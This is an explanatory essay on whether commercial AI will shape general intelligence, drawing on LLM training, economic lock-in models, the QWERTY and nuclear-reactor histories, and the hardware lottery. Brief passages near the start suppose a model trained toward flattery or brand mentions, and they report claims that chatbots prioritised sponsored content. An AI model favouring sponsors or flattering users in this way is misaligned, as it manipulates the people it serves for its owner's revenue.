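# Whether Narrow, Commercially Driven AI Is a Good Basis for General Intelligence

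## The argument and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the ability of a computer system to handle new problems in most domains about as well as people can. Most AI products that companies have sold so far have much more limited uses, such as recommending films, recognising faces or pricing advertisements. Over the past few years, some of the same companies have also released chatbots and other systems that do a wide range of work, and several say AGI is their goal.

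Some writers argue that AGI will develop from these commercial products and retain their profit-driven aims. Others expect it to develop in a different way and draw little from the products. The disagreement, which predates chatbots, mixes several questions that have separate answers, partly because people use words like "narrow" and "objective" loosely.

### Specialised and general systems

A specialised system, called "narrow AI" or "weak AI" in older writing, does one task or a small family of tasks. In the policy paper *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, Jerome Glenn lists AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, alongside income-tax software and Google Maps, and notes that many such programs already outdo people at their one job. But the AI researcher Ben Goertzel writes in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) that if the task or setting changes a little, a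 person usually has to reprogram or reconfigure the system before it works well again.

People build specialised systems anyway because generality takes a lot of resources. Peter Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997. If its designers had also wanted it to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose illness, it would not have become champion, other things being equal.

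The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997. Goertzel popularised it as the title of a 2005 collection, after discussing it with contributors including Voss and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. No precise definition is generally accepted. In a podcast interview, Digital Disruption's *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*, Goertzel informally describes artificial general intelligence as the ability to generalise roughly as well as people can, including making leaps beyond anything the system's makers taught it.

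General-purpose AI falls between narrow AI and AGI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term for models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks. The line between narrow and general-purpose AI is unclear. Glenn puts DeepMind's Gato in a "gray area" because a single network with a single set of weights could do 604 different tasks, from captioning images to stacking blocks with a robot arm. He classifies AlphaFold as narrow AI, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts its successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to other problems about molecules.

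### How developers make a language model

The dispute today centres on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. An LLM is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. An algorithm sets the weights by measuring the error in the network's output and adjusting them slightly to reduce it. Most leading models use a network design called the transformer, in which a mechanism called attention picks out the parts of the input that matter most for the output.

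Developers first collect and filter a huge body of data. The next stage, pretraining, is the largest. The model usually has to predict the next word of a text (strictly the next "token", a word or a piece of one). If it gave probability p to the word that really came next, its penalty is −log p, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The sole objective is to lower the average penalty over the whole collection. Predicting well across billions or trillions of examples requires grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, so this simple and apparently narrow objective can produce a broad model. Pretraining runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

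A freshly pretrained model continues text and is awkward to use for much else. Fine-tuning trains it further on examples, such as a large set of radiological images or well-answered questions. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, the answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from human judgements of which answer is better or, for mathematics or code, from an automatic check that the answer is correct.

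To turn the model into a product, the company adds components such as a chat window, web search and filters. GPT-5 is a model in this sense, and ChatGPT is a system that contains it. After release, the company studies how people use the system and often fine-tunes the existing model again instead of repeating pretraining. Developers also use distillation, in which they train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Any claim that one AI system descends from another has to start from these details, because continued fine-tuning passes the weights themselves to the next version, while distillation passes only data.

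### Purpose, objective and disposition

Commerce affects some parts of this process more than others, which people forget when they talk about what a company's AI "wants". Three things need separate names. The deployment purpose is what the owner uses the system for. The training objective is the quantity that training increases or decreases. The learned disposition is what the trained system tends to do, including in situations it did not encounter in training.

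An advertising company might run a free chatbot for the purpose of earning revenue. The objective in pretraining is the prediction penalty, which does not include sales, and in fine-tuning it may be a score that human raters give for helpful answers. The resulting chatbot might have no tendency to sell anything, and all the revenue could come from a banner below the answer. If the company decided to reward the model for each purchase, the objective would change but the purpose would not. Even then, the model's disposition might not be a drive for sales. Training strengthens whatever raised the score, which could be flattery or a habit of mentioning brand names, and only tests of the finished model would reveal which.

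In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for logged-in adults in the United States on its Free and Go tiers. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) states that ads do not influence the answers, which amounts to a promise to keep its commercial purpose from affecting what the model does. People had reason to want such a promise. PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* (2026) recalls reports from December 2025 that OpenAI's models could give priority to sponsored content in their responses. A company could bring that about through training or through instructions given to the model at the time of use. The instructions would leave the weights unchanged, which matters a lot for what later systems inherit.

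*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document on how it wants its Claude models to behave, states both a purpose and a hoped-for disposition. It calls Claude central to the company's commercial success, and says the company wants Claude to have good values and be genuinely helpful. Good values are a target for the disposition, but the developers still have to find objectives that produce them, and stating the target doesn't establish that they have.

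### Four premises

With those terms in place, the case against the commercial path comes down to four premises:

1. General systems will descend from today's specialised ones.
2. Objectives pass down along the line of descent.
3. Commerce picks objectives that a careful designer would not.
4. The choice is hard to undo later.

If the premise about descent is false, and general intelligence comes from a design that doesn't build on commercial products, the objectives of those products may still do harm while the products are in use, but they have no special influence on AGI. Descent is a matter of degree, though. An earlier system can shape a later one through ideas, weights, data, hardware, and the organisations that do the work. A new design that shares no weights with any chatbot could still run on chips that companies bought for chatbots.

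If AGI descends from commercial AI but does not inherit its objectives, it could be no worse for that origin. Later developers would reuse the useful techniques, or even the weights, and their own training would determine how the system behaves. The distinction between objective and disposition matters most for the premise that objectives are inherited. Developers apply an objective during training and can quickly replace it, but a disposition that the old objective left in the weights could persist.

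The premise about commerce is the one people most often take for granted. If it is false, the first two premises count in favour of the present path. Customers pay for assistants that follow instructions and get things right, and a careful designer might want much the same. Systems that inherited those traits would then be better for their commercial origins.

The conclusion is weaker without the last premise, that early choices are hard to reverse. Developers could then notice that an early choice was poor and replace it, at some cost, and a bad basis would do harm for only a few years. A choice can be hard to reverse because the disposition it produced is hard to train away. The market can also make it hard to reverse, through what economists call lock-in, when leaving an adopted technology costs more than any single adopter will pay. A disposition that is easy to train away in a laboratory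 might persist for decades if no company could afford to be the first to remove it.

### Where the argument comes from

None of the writers who come closest to this argument sets out all four premises. Piero Scaruffi (2018), in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, provides the premise about what AGI will descend from, which he bases on who funds AI research. Military agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used to fund most of it, and corporations that depend on advertising have since joined them. He concludes that the first AGI is more likely to be "the descendant of a military machine or of an advertising algorithm" than to evolve from humanitarian software. This is a sensible guess about who will pay for AGI, but it falls well short of showing that the machine will take on its funder's aims, since DARPA also funded the early internet and that did not make e-mail warlike.

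Goertzel says more about how commercial aims might shape an AGI. He leads SingularityNET, a project to build AGI on a decentralised network, so he has a stake in the matter. In the interview with Digital Disruption, he says that a company whose business is getting people to click on ads and buy things has no use for a maximally empathetic AI, since such a system might realise that the customer would be better off not buying. He contrasts an AGI that grows up doing things that benefit people, such as education and medicine, with one that developers train to make money and only later fit with guardrails. In the first case, he says, reinforcement learning instils the idea of benefit deeply. He would prefer an AGI with open code and open training data, run on machines owned by tens of thousands of people in many countries, with one vote per person on how it develops.

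This is an argument from analogy with child-rearing, and Goertzel offers no experiment to support it. He also concedes that no theory can settle whether an open network would be safer than control by a powerful government. But researchers can check the analogy's claim that what a system learns early goes deeper than what developers add late. Goertzel's optimism depends on the same claim. He sees no reason to expect that an AGI built to be compassionate would suddenly turn on everyone. If early training is that durable, its effects last whether they are good or bad. He also argues that a powerful party that built early AGI to serve its own interests could make life very unpleasant for five, ten or twenty years, whatever the later superintelligence was like. This could happen even if the effects of early training did not last.

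Glenn contributes the premise about reversal, in a strong form. He writes in his abstract that the initial conditions of AGI "will determine" whether artificial superintelligence, by which he means AGI so advanced that it sets its own goals, evolves to benefit humanity. He later softens this to "will determine or at least influence". Most of the dispute is about whether initial conditions determine the outcome or only influence it, because nearly everyone could accept the weaker claim. Glenn is also writing about the step from AGI to superintelligence, so applying his claim to the earlier step from commercial products to AGI takes a further argument. His list of desirable initial conditions includes the values that standards bodies have already agreed for narrow AI, so he would welcome some inheritance from specialised systems.

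### Whether applied AI leads to general AI at all

Researchers have long argued over whether useful, specialised programs are a road to general intelligence or a distraction from it. Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, wrote in *Eye on the Prize* (1995) that AI began with the aim of general problem-solving but drifted towards "performance programs" with highly specialised skills. In his later history of AI, he blamed a growing conservatism for the concentration on "weak AI", here meaning aids to human thought, at the expense of attempts to mechanise human-level intelligence. Habrador's *Book review* (2015) of that history explains that researchers became cautious because critics had mocked AI for promising too much, and they did not want to risk their respectability once they finally had solid results.

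On this account, AI became narrow as much because of professional caution as because of profit.

Voss accepted that specialised research would eventually reach general intelligence, but wrote that without deliberate guidance it would do so only by a "long, inefficient process". In his view, a direct path would begin with the ability to learn and let the system pick up specialised skills by itself. He argued that a general system can learn any speciality, but that the reverse does not hold. His objection is about speed, and someone who fears AGI might consider the slower route an advantage.

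The harder objection is that improving narrow AI doesn't lead to general AI at all. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the term "first-step fallacy" for treating every improvement in a program as progress along a continuum that ends in general AI. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes the same criticism in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), citing admirers who greeted Deep Blue, then IBM's quiz-playing Watson, then the language model GPT-3 as a first step or a step towards general AI. The criticism holds up well for Deep Blue but now looks mistaken for GPT-3, whose successors do such a wide range of work. The monkey comparison exposes a bad inference, but it doesn't help anyone identify in advance which improvements won't lead to general AI.

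Goertzel named the discontinuous view the "core AGI hypothesis" in 2014. On this view, building broad, strongly generalising intelligence is qualitatively different from building narrower kinds. According to him, most people around the AGI conferences he has run since 2006 work under some version of the hypothesis, while newer deep learning enthusiasts tend to expect that gradually improving current networks will produce general intelligence. In 2023 he saw nothing close to a consensus.

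Two further positions fall between these. Nilsson predicted in 1995 that future general programs would use specialised ones as tools, much as people do. This has partly come true, since LLM-based systems now use web browsers, code interpreters and proof checkers. But a general system could use many commercial programs without inheriting their objectives, just as a person who uses a calculator takes on none of its design. The other position comes from Ted Goertzel, a sociologist and Ben Goertzel's father, who compared six applied fields: heart pacemakers, socialist economic planning, computer-based trading, self-driving cars, medicine, and surveillance together with "sousveillance", in which ordinary people record the authorities. According to the abstract in the Lifeboat Foundation's *The path to more general artificial intelligence*, he concluded that the next period would require a merger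 of narrow and strong approaches, because programmers wanted software that could act independently in complex environments. Six hand-picked fields cannot establish a law of development, but they do suggest that applied work itself might create pressure towards generality once customers want an agent instead of a tool.

### Two senses of "good basis"

Voss and Scaruffi both criticize the ordinary path of AI development, but for very different reasons. Voss asks whether it can lead to general intelligence, and how fast. Scaruffi worries about what sort of general intelligence it would produce. The same path could therefore be a good basis for general intelligence by one standard and a terrible one by the other.

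Whether a system counts as AGI depends on the test used. In a 2005 article that Goertzel quotes, Nilsson proposed a practical test of human-level AI, which is whether machines can do most of the tasks people do for pay. Goertzel objects that a system could do 95 per cent of human jobs because it had been trained on each one, yet still be unable to go well beyond its training. Companies have a strong incentive to build systems that pass Nilsson's test, but it is much less clear that those systems would also have the ability Goertzel describes.

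The two senses are also in tension. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has called LLMs an off-ramp on the road to AGI. If he is right, the habits LLMs acquire from commercial training matter less for AGI, because LLMs do not lead to it. A critic who holds both that LLMs are a dead end and that their commercial objectives will shape AGI therefore has to explain how else those objectives would reach it. Goertzel can do so because he expects LLMs to serve as components of AGI, though he doubts they will become AGI alone, and a component might bring its dispositions into the larger system.

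"Narrow" no longer describes the leading models well. Goertzel still applied the word in 2023, arguing that LLMs were "closed-scope" systems whose scope, the tasks that appear on the internet, happened to be enormous. He was judging the models of mid-2023, including GPT-4, and extending his judgment to the models of late 2026 would require new evidence. The path of development is still narrow, however. Most leading models are large transformers, and Goertzel complains that big companies neglect other methods. Much of the later training goes into work that customers pay for or that a computer can grade, and coding is both. Developers also pretrain each model for breadth and specialise it afterwards, which reverses the order in the first premise. So if AGI has a commercial ancestor, it could be a model that was already broad when its owners began fitting it to a market, rather than a narrow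 program, such as one for advertising, that was later expanded.

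## How early adoption can fix a technology in place

Economists had long studied the premise that early choices are hard to undo before anyone applied it to AI. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, called a sequence of economic changes path-dependent if events far in the past, including chance ones, can have an important influence on its outcome. Much of the later literature is about how a small early lead could settle a contest between technologies, and whether people end up worse off when it does.

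### Arthur's model

The best-known model of lock-in comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur, who set it out in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. The version published in 1989 has over 13,000 citations, according to Page's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*.

Two technologies, A and B, do the same job. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and half naturally prefer A while half prefer B. Each buyer must immediately replace a machine that has just worn out, so they pick whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and keep it. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price or promote it.

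Arthur then adds increasing returns, meaning that the more people have adopted a technology, the more it is worth to the next buyer. This happens with many new machines because use exposes their faults and makers fix them. Supersonic aircraft, for instance, improved rapidly once people had experience flying them.

Suppose a buyer values the favourite at f and the rival at g before counting other users, and each earlier adopter adds r. If F people already use the favourite and G use the rival, the buyer compares f + rF with g + rG. The rival is the better buy when

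g + rG > f + rF, which rearranges to G − F > (f − g)/r.

So the buyer switches once the rival's lead in adopters exceeds the strength of the buyer's own preference divided by the value of one extra adopter. For a given lead, the total number of adopters makes no difference.

While the lead is small, everyone buys their favourite. The next buyer is equally likely to be of either type, so the lead follows what mathematicians call a random walk, going up or down by one with equal chance. But if A's lead passes the threshold of the people who prefer B, they start buying A too, and the lead can only grow. The same happens in reverse if B's lead passes the threshold of the people who prefer A. A random walk between two such barriers eventually hits one of them with probability one, so one technology gets all the later buyers and its market share climbs towards 100 per cent. Someone who knew everybody's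 preferences could predict that one technology would take over, but not which one.

This result depends on increasing returns. If each adopter made a technology less attractive, as when hydroelectric companies use up the best dam sites, buyers would move towards whichever technology was behind, and the market would split evenly. It would also split evenly if adoption didn't affect the payoff. The lead would fluctuate, but typically only by about the square root of the number of buyers, which becomes a smaller fraction of the market as the number of buyers grows.

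### A worked example

Suppose each type of buyer values its favourite technology at 10 and the other at 8, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its value. The threshold is a lead of (10 − 8)/0.5 = 4 adopters, at which a buyer who prefers the trailing technology is indifferent. We assume this buyer stays with the favourite. At a lead of 5, the buyer switches, and from then on both types choose the leading technology.

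Let p(x) be the chance that A wins when it is ahead by x. The next buyer moves the lead up or down with equal probability, so p(x) is the average of p(x + 1) and p(x − 1). That makes p a straight line, running from 0 when A is five behind to 1 when it is five ahead:

p(x) = (x + 5)/10.

When the two technologies are level, each wins half the time. A technology with a lead of 3 wins 80 per cent of the time, though that lead might come from three buyers who happened to turn up early. By similar reasoning, the contest lasts for another 25 − x² buyers on average, where x is the current lead, so it lasts for another 25 when the technologies are level.

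Reversing A's lead quickly becomes expensive. When A has just reached a lead of 5, someone who prefers B gets only 0.5 more from A, so a subsidy slightly above that would get them to buy B instead. At a lead of 100, the subsidy would have to exceed 48, almost five times what B was worth to that person at the start.

The numbers depend heavily on the strength of the returns. If each adopter adds 0.1 instead of 0.5, the contest ends only when one technology leads by 21, which takes 441 buyers on average, and a lead of 3 raises the chance of winning only to 57 per cent. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical restatement, gives a formula for unequal groups of buyers. For the original example, the formula implies that if 60 per cent of buyers prefer A, B still takes the market about 12 per cent of the time.

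Arthur thought the most common real case was simpler. People adopt a technology because it suits current conditions, and by the time those conditions change, users and equipment have adapted to it. In the example, if the first five buyers all prefer A and everyone after them prefers B, A still takes the whole market. His real examples include the programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of British railways, both of which engineers originally chose for good reasons.

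Two technologies can also coexist. If the gains from adoption level off before either technology's lead is large enough to win over the other's buyers, each group may keep choosing its favourite indefinitely. Differences in buyers' needs have a similar effect. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine, the ring and the mule, shared the market into the 1920s because the ring worked well only with a narrow range of cotton grades, and manufacturers had access to different grades.

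### When the worse technology wins

Neither technology is better overall in that example, so it does little harm if chance picks the winner. Arthur's 1989 paper has a table in which one of them clearly is better in the long run. All buyers are alike, and the payoff depends on how many people have already adopted:

| Earlier adopters | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
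| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 20 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 34 |

The first buyer compares 10 with 4 and chooses A. The gap is at least as large for every later buyer, so nobody chooses B, even though it would have overtaken A after thirty adoptions. This outcome doesn't depend on chance. A subsidy of just over 6 would have persuaded the first buyer to choose B, but after a hundred people have bought A, it would take more than 16.

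*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) objects that the outcome depends on what buyers know. If the payoff depends on how many people eventually adopt, as it does with a shared standard, informed buyers who expect a large market would all choose B from the start. That can happen, but the same buyers would all choose A if each expected the others to, because the only user of B would get a payoff of just 4. Arthur had already suggested that expectations with little basis could become self-fulfilling.

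Alternatively, each buyer's payoff may be fixed on the day of purchase. Everyone would then rather wait, so somebody has to pay the first buyers. Liebowitz and Margolis compare this to two towns competing for firms. A landowner can offer cheap leases to the first firms and recover the money in rent from later ones. A hundred buyers would receive a total payoff of 1,450 from A and 1,750 from B, so an owner of B could afford to outbid an owner of A.

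Arthur rules this out in his model by assuming that nobody owns the technologies. The assumption is wrong for a patented machine but reasonable for a published method that anyone can copy, because whoever paid to develop the method early on could not charge later users.

Home video is Liebowitz and Margolis's main evidence that owners do overturn early leads. Sony began selling its Betamax recorder in April 1975, about two years before the rival VHS reached American shops under the RCA brand in the summer of 1977. By mid-1979 VHS was outselling Beta by more than two to one in the United States, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. Buyers valued the longer recordings that VHS's larger cassette allowed. Of four reviews in *Consumer Reports*, two favoured VHS, one favoured Beta and one found no difference, although people often remember Beta as having the better picture.

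### The keyboard dispute

David's example of a bad outcome was the QWERTY keyboard. As Arthur tells the story, Christopher Sholes found in 1873 that his typewriter's type bars jammed when the keys were in alphabetical order. He rearranged the keys so that for most words the bars came up from different directions. The Remington sewing-machine factory made about a thousand of the typewriters, employers bought them, typists learned the layout, and other manufacturers copied it.

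David identified three conditions that kept the QWERTY keyboard layout in place. Typists' skills had to match the keyboard, each new QWERTY typist made the layout cheaper for employers to choose, and retraining was costly. Something similar may happen in AI if chips and programs are designed for one kind of neural network.

David also argued that the industry had standardised on the wrong layout. August Dvorak had introduced a rival in 1932, and David repeated a claim that typists who switched to it would recover the cost of retraining within ten days of starting. The story spread widely. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) collected newspaper and magazine articles that used it as proof that markets settle on bad standards. Some of the articles added that QWERTY was designed to slow typists down.

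The evidence that Dvorak's layout is better than QWERTY is poor. According to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, a 1944 US Navy study reported speed gains of up to 75 per cent among retrained typists, but a 1956 study for the US General Services Administration found QWERTY at least as efficient. *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a web page about the layout, concedes that the Navy experiments were biased at best and that the later study was properly controlled. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior.

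In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) replied mostly with arguments about method. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists hadn't found it profitable to change keyboards. David called the question circular because it assumes that markets correct any mistake worth correcting. He also asked why the burden of proof should fall only on people who doubt that markets reach the best outcome.

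David's argument is reasonable for technologies that are useful only if others switch too. But a company that retrains its own typists gets most of the benefit itself, so if retraining paid for itself in ten days, some company should have noticed. The QWERTY keyboard is good evidence that a design can outlast the problem it solved by more than a century, though it does little to show that the world has lost much as a result.

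David's reply is more useful on what a historian has to show, which is that several paths were workable and that people would probably have stayed on any of them once they had started. If a powerful actor chose the path deliberately, the historian must also show that the actor gave little weight to the consequences that matter to people now. This second condition is close to what critics of commercial AI have in mind, and nuclear power fits it better than typewriters do.

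### Light-water reactors

Most nuclear reactors need a coolant to carry away heat and a moderator to slow neutrons so that they split more uranium. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both. Ordinary water also absorbs some neutrons, so the fuel has to be enriched. Canada developed reactors that use heavy water, which absorbs far fewer, and Britain and France began with graphite moderators and gas cooling. Both alternatives could run on natural uranium.

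The US Navy wanted a reactor that would fit inside a submarine. Light water allowed a compact core, engineers already knew how to handle hot water under pressure, and the country had enrichment plants left from the bomb programme. The first nuclear submarine, USS *Nautilus*, went to sea in January 1955. The Navy tried liquid sodium as the coolant in its next nuclear submarine, had trouble with leaks, and replaced the reactor with a water-cooled design.

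When the government wanted a civilian power station quickly, the Navy's reactor group under Hyman Rickover had a design close to ready. The station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, started up in 1957 and used pressurised light water. Westinghouse, which had built the *Nautilus* reactor, and its competitor General Electric then sold light-water plants to electricity companies. From 1963 they offered some at fixed prices and lost heavily on them. These losses were the kind of subsidy to pioneers that Liebowitz and Margolis describe, except that they supported the design that was already ahead. France dropped its gas-cooled design in 1969 and switched to light water.

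In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), Cowan concludes that light water came to dominate the market largely because the Navy adopted it early and developed it heavily, although experts considered other designs better. By the time the alternatives were ready, light water already had years of operating experience. The Navy played the role of the first five buyers in the worked example, and hardly any later buyer shared its needs.

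Electricity companies adopted a reactor design from submarines, along with its drawbacks. A compact core produces a lot of heat in a small space, so if cooling fails, operators have less time to respond than they would with a bulky graphite core. That matters more in a large power station near a city than in a small reactor surrounded by sea. The companies didn't have to share the Navy's aims to end up with its design. If AI followed the same pattern, a general system could keep awkward properties of a commercial product long after its owners had stopped caring about the original market.

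One weakness of the case as evidence about commerce is that the state did much of the choosing. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017), federal policy directed the development of commercial nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Commission accounted for about a fifth of all federal research spending just after the war, and roughly 40 per cent of its research spending went on power reactors. A law limiting the industry's liability for accidents may have been worth at least as much as the commission's civilian reactor research from 1954 to 1972. Without government procurement and subsidies, private companies might have chosen differently.

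The other weakness is the word "inferior". Calling a mature design inferior means comparing it with designs that received much less development, and nobody knows how good those would have become. Arthur's suggestion that steam cars might have beaten petrol cars if engineers had worked on them as hard has the same problem. So does *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026), which extends the idea of lock-in to whole sciences and gives chemical rockets as one example of a technology that the Cold War entrenched at the expense of alternatives. Liebowitz and Margolis say of the electric car that such claims can be neither refuted nor supported with real examples. Britain offers a partial check, since it stayed with gas-cooled reactors for decades and then chose light water for its next station, Sizewell B. Light water may have been the better design all along, or the rest of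 the world's experience with it may have made it better by the 1980s.

### Three degrees of path dependence

Much of this dispute comes from using one term for three different situations, which Liebowitz and Margolis separate into degrees.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice lasts but does no harm. For example, someone who parts their hair on the left one morning may do so for life. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out badly and is expensive to change, but nobody could have known that at the time. In third-degree path dependence, the error was avoidable because a better option was feasible and someone knew, or could have found out, that it was better. This third category also covers a bad choice that people could profitably reverse today but don't.

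QWERTY is a third-degree case if the ten-day payback is real, and probably a first-degree one if it isn't. Light-water reactors look like a second-degree case at most, because the Navy chose sensibly for submarines and nobody in the 1950s had shown that another design would produce cheaper or safer electricity.

The argument about AI requires a third-degree error. A second-degree error would be enough to make the commercial path turn out badly, but it would give no one a reason to act differently now. Critics say that commerce leads to objectives a careful designer would reject, which implies that such a designer can already recognise the mistake. They must therefore name an alternative that is available and worth all the money and effort it would take, including the effort of getting people to adopt it. Goertzel's decentralised network is a candidate, but he concedes that no theory can show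 it would be safer, so it doesn't yet meet that standard.

Liebowitz and Margolis think third-degree cases are rare, because people who would gain from a better path will pay to get onto it. In 1995 they knew of no convincing example that market activity had sustained. This is a strong argument against the worry that commercial AI leads to a dead end. If another route to general intelligence looked more promising, the companies and investors who took it could expect to make a fortune, so they have good reason to look for one.

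This argument is much weaker when applied to safety. The payoffs in Arthur's table go to the people who adopt the technology, whereas a badly built general intelligence could harm people who never bought anything from its makers, including people not yet born. A customer who is happy with a chatbot has little reason to pay extra so that its distant successor turns out well. Liebowitz and Margolis note that others cite missing markets and unborn parties as reasons for market failure. They answer that private action may still find a remedy, or that no remedy may exist. That answer is persuasive for videotape, where the people choosing a format were the ones who had to live with it, but less so for AGI, where most of the people harmed by a bad choice would have no part in making it.

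## Why AI research stays close to what sells

Companies don't explore every route to general intelligence, even though finding a better one could make them a fortune. A new idea has to run on existing chips and compete for staff and computing time with products that customers are already paying for. If a company proves that the idea works, rivals may copy it. Any of these problems can lead companies to drop a good idea before anyone has tested it properly.

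### Chips built for video games

Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery", in the paper *The Hardware Lottery*, for when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. The main example is neural networks.

Most of the work in running a neural network is matrix multiplication. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the results. A layer of 1,000 units with 1,000 inputs therefore needs a million multiplications for each example, none of which depends on another's result. An ordinary computer processor, or CPU, is good at long sequences of varied instructions, but works through them more or less one at a time and fetches its data from memory through a single channel. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, does the same simple calculation on many numbers at once, because drawing video game images requires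 this.

By the end of the 1980s, researchers had most of the ideas behind deep learning, which uses networks with many layers. These included backpropagation, the algorithm that works out how much each weight contributed to an error. But they lacked machines that could run it on deep networks, and the field took about three decades to accept the approach. Researchers began using GPUs in the 2000s, and Hooker compares two experiments to show how much difference this made. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

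This history complicates the claim that commerce narrows AI, because the market revived neural networks after most researchers had neglected them. Engineers built special machines for AI in the 1980s and 1990s, but according to Hooker, most of them suited logic programs, which were then in fashion, and chips for neural networks had too few buyers to pay for their development. The maker of one of these AI machines, the Connection Machine, went bankrupt after its DARPA money ran out. People who played video games later paid for the chips that made the revival possible, though nobody had chosen neural networks on their merits.

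Since then, chipmakers have designed chips specifically for neural networks, which makes another upset less likely. Hooker wrote in 2020 that a new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop. It pays for itself only if demand lasts more than three years, so designers aim at models that already have customers. Capsule networks, an experimental design for computer vision, suffered as a result. They were meant to better handle rotated objects and the way parts make up a whole. They ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Hooker doesn't claim that capsule networks were the future, and admits that it is hard to know which failed ideas would have succeeded on other hardware. It is similarly hard for critics of light-water reactors to know which rejected reactor designs would have succeeded.

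Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg (2025), in *All in on MatMul?*, warn that matrix multiplication dominates both AI hardware and AI research, and that relying on it entirely risks a monoculture. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that this could hold back text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it one word at a time. The example is doubtful because text diffusion models also rely on matrix multiplication, usually in a transformer, and Google demonstrated one in May 2025.

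Graph-based designs are a better candidate. In the late 1990s, Goertzel designed a system called Webmind around a huge knowledge graph, which stores facts as points joined by links. He said on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show that it was hard to make it run efficiently on the computers of the time. A program that follows links often has to read one fact to find the next, which could be anywhere in memory, so a GPU would spend much of its time waiting for data.

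In *The perfect architecture for OpenCog?*, Saraiva de Queiroz (2017) told the developers of OpenCog, a later project of Goertzel's, about a DARPA plan for a chip that could fetch scattered data very quickly. In *Atomspace & Pattern Matcher on Graphcore IPU?*, Goertzel (2019) asked colleagues whether Graphcore's chips would make OpenCog's graph store much faster. He expected that moving the store to those chips would take a lot of work. Still, Webmind ran into trouble before GPUs had much to do with AI, so the success of game chips can't be the whole explanation.

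Software matters at least as much. In the interview with Digital Disruption, Goertzel says that Nvidia, the leading maker of GPUs, "did wonders" by writing libraries of scientific routines for its chips, and that other approaches to AGI have had nothing comparable. He has spent much of the past three years trying to build an equivalent. Nvidia's software is a clear case of Arthur's increasing returns, because everyone who uses it leaves more code for the next person to borrow.

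*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that, conversely, researchers can direct the design of hardware by writing algorithms for upcoming chips, which gives chipmakers a market. One of its examples is hardware for sparse networks, which saves computation by skipping weights equal to zero. This could well succeed, because the companies that buy the most AI chips would save money immediately. A chip for knowledge graphs would be much harder to sell. Few people will buy it until large knowledge graphs work well, which may itself require the chip.

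### What the discoverer can keep

Cheap, flexible hardware wouldn't remove the bias towards what sells. *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) presents an economic model of how companies choose what to research. In the model, companies race towards easy but less valuable discoveries and favour work where they can keep a larger share of the value they create.

Suppose a company can assign a team to either foundational research or a product. The research is worth 30 to society, but the company would get only 8 of that because others can copy the result and build on it. The product is worth 10 to society, and the company keeps all of it. The company chooses the product because it earns 2 more, which leaves society 20 worse off than if it had chosen the research.

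The company would choose the foundational work if it received slightly more than 2 extra for it, but a general research subsidy would not change its decision. If the government raised every reward by half, the company would compare 12 for the foundational work with 15 for the product and still choose the product. A flat prize of 5 for any discovery would leave it comparing 13 with 15. The money has to go only to the foundational work, so the official who pays it must judge the value of something nobody has discovered yet. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, quoted by Marginal Revolution (2017), common policies like patents and prizes may even do worse than no policy.

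Racing can lead companies to choose a less valuable method even if the winner keeps everything. Suppose a careful method takes two years and is worth 30, a quick one takes one year and is worth 10, and whoever finishes first takes the whole market. If two companies both use the careful method, each has an even chance of winning and expects 15, so neither gains by switching. If four companies use it, each expects only 7.5, and any one of them would do better by switching to the quick method and getting a certain 10. The other three would then get nothing by continuing, so they would switch too. Society ends up with 10 instead of 30 because more companies joined the race.

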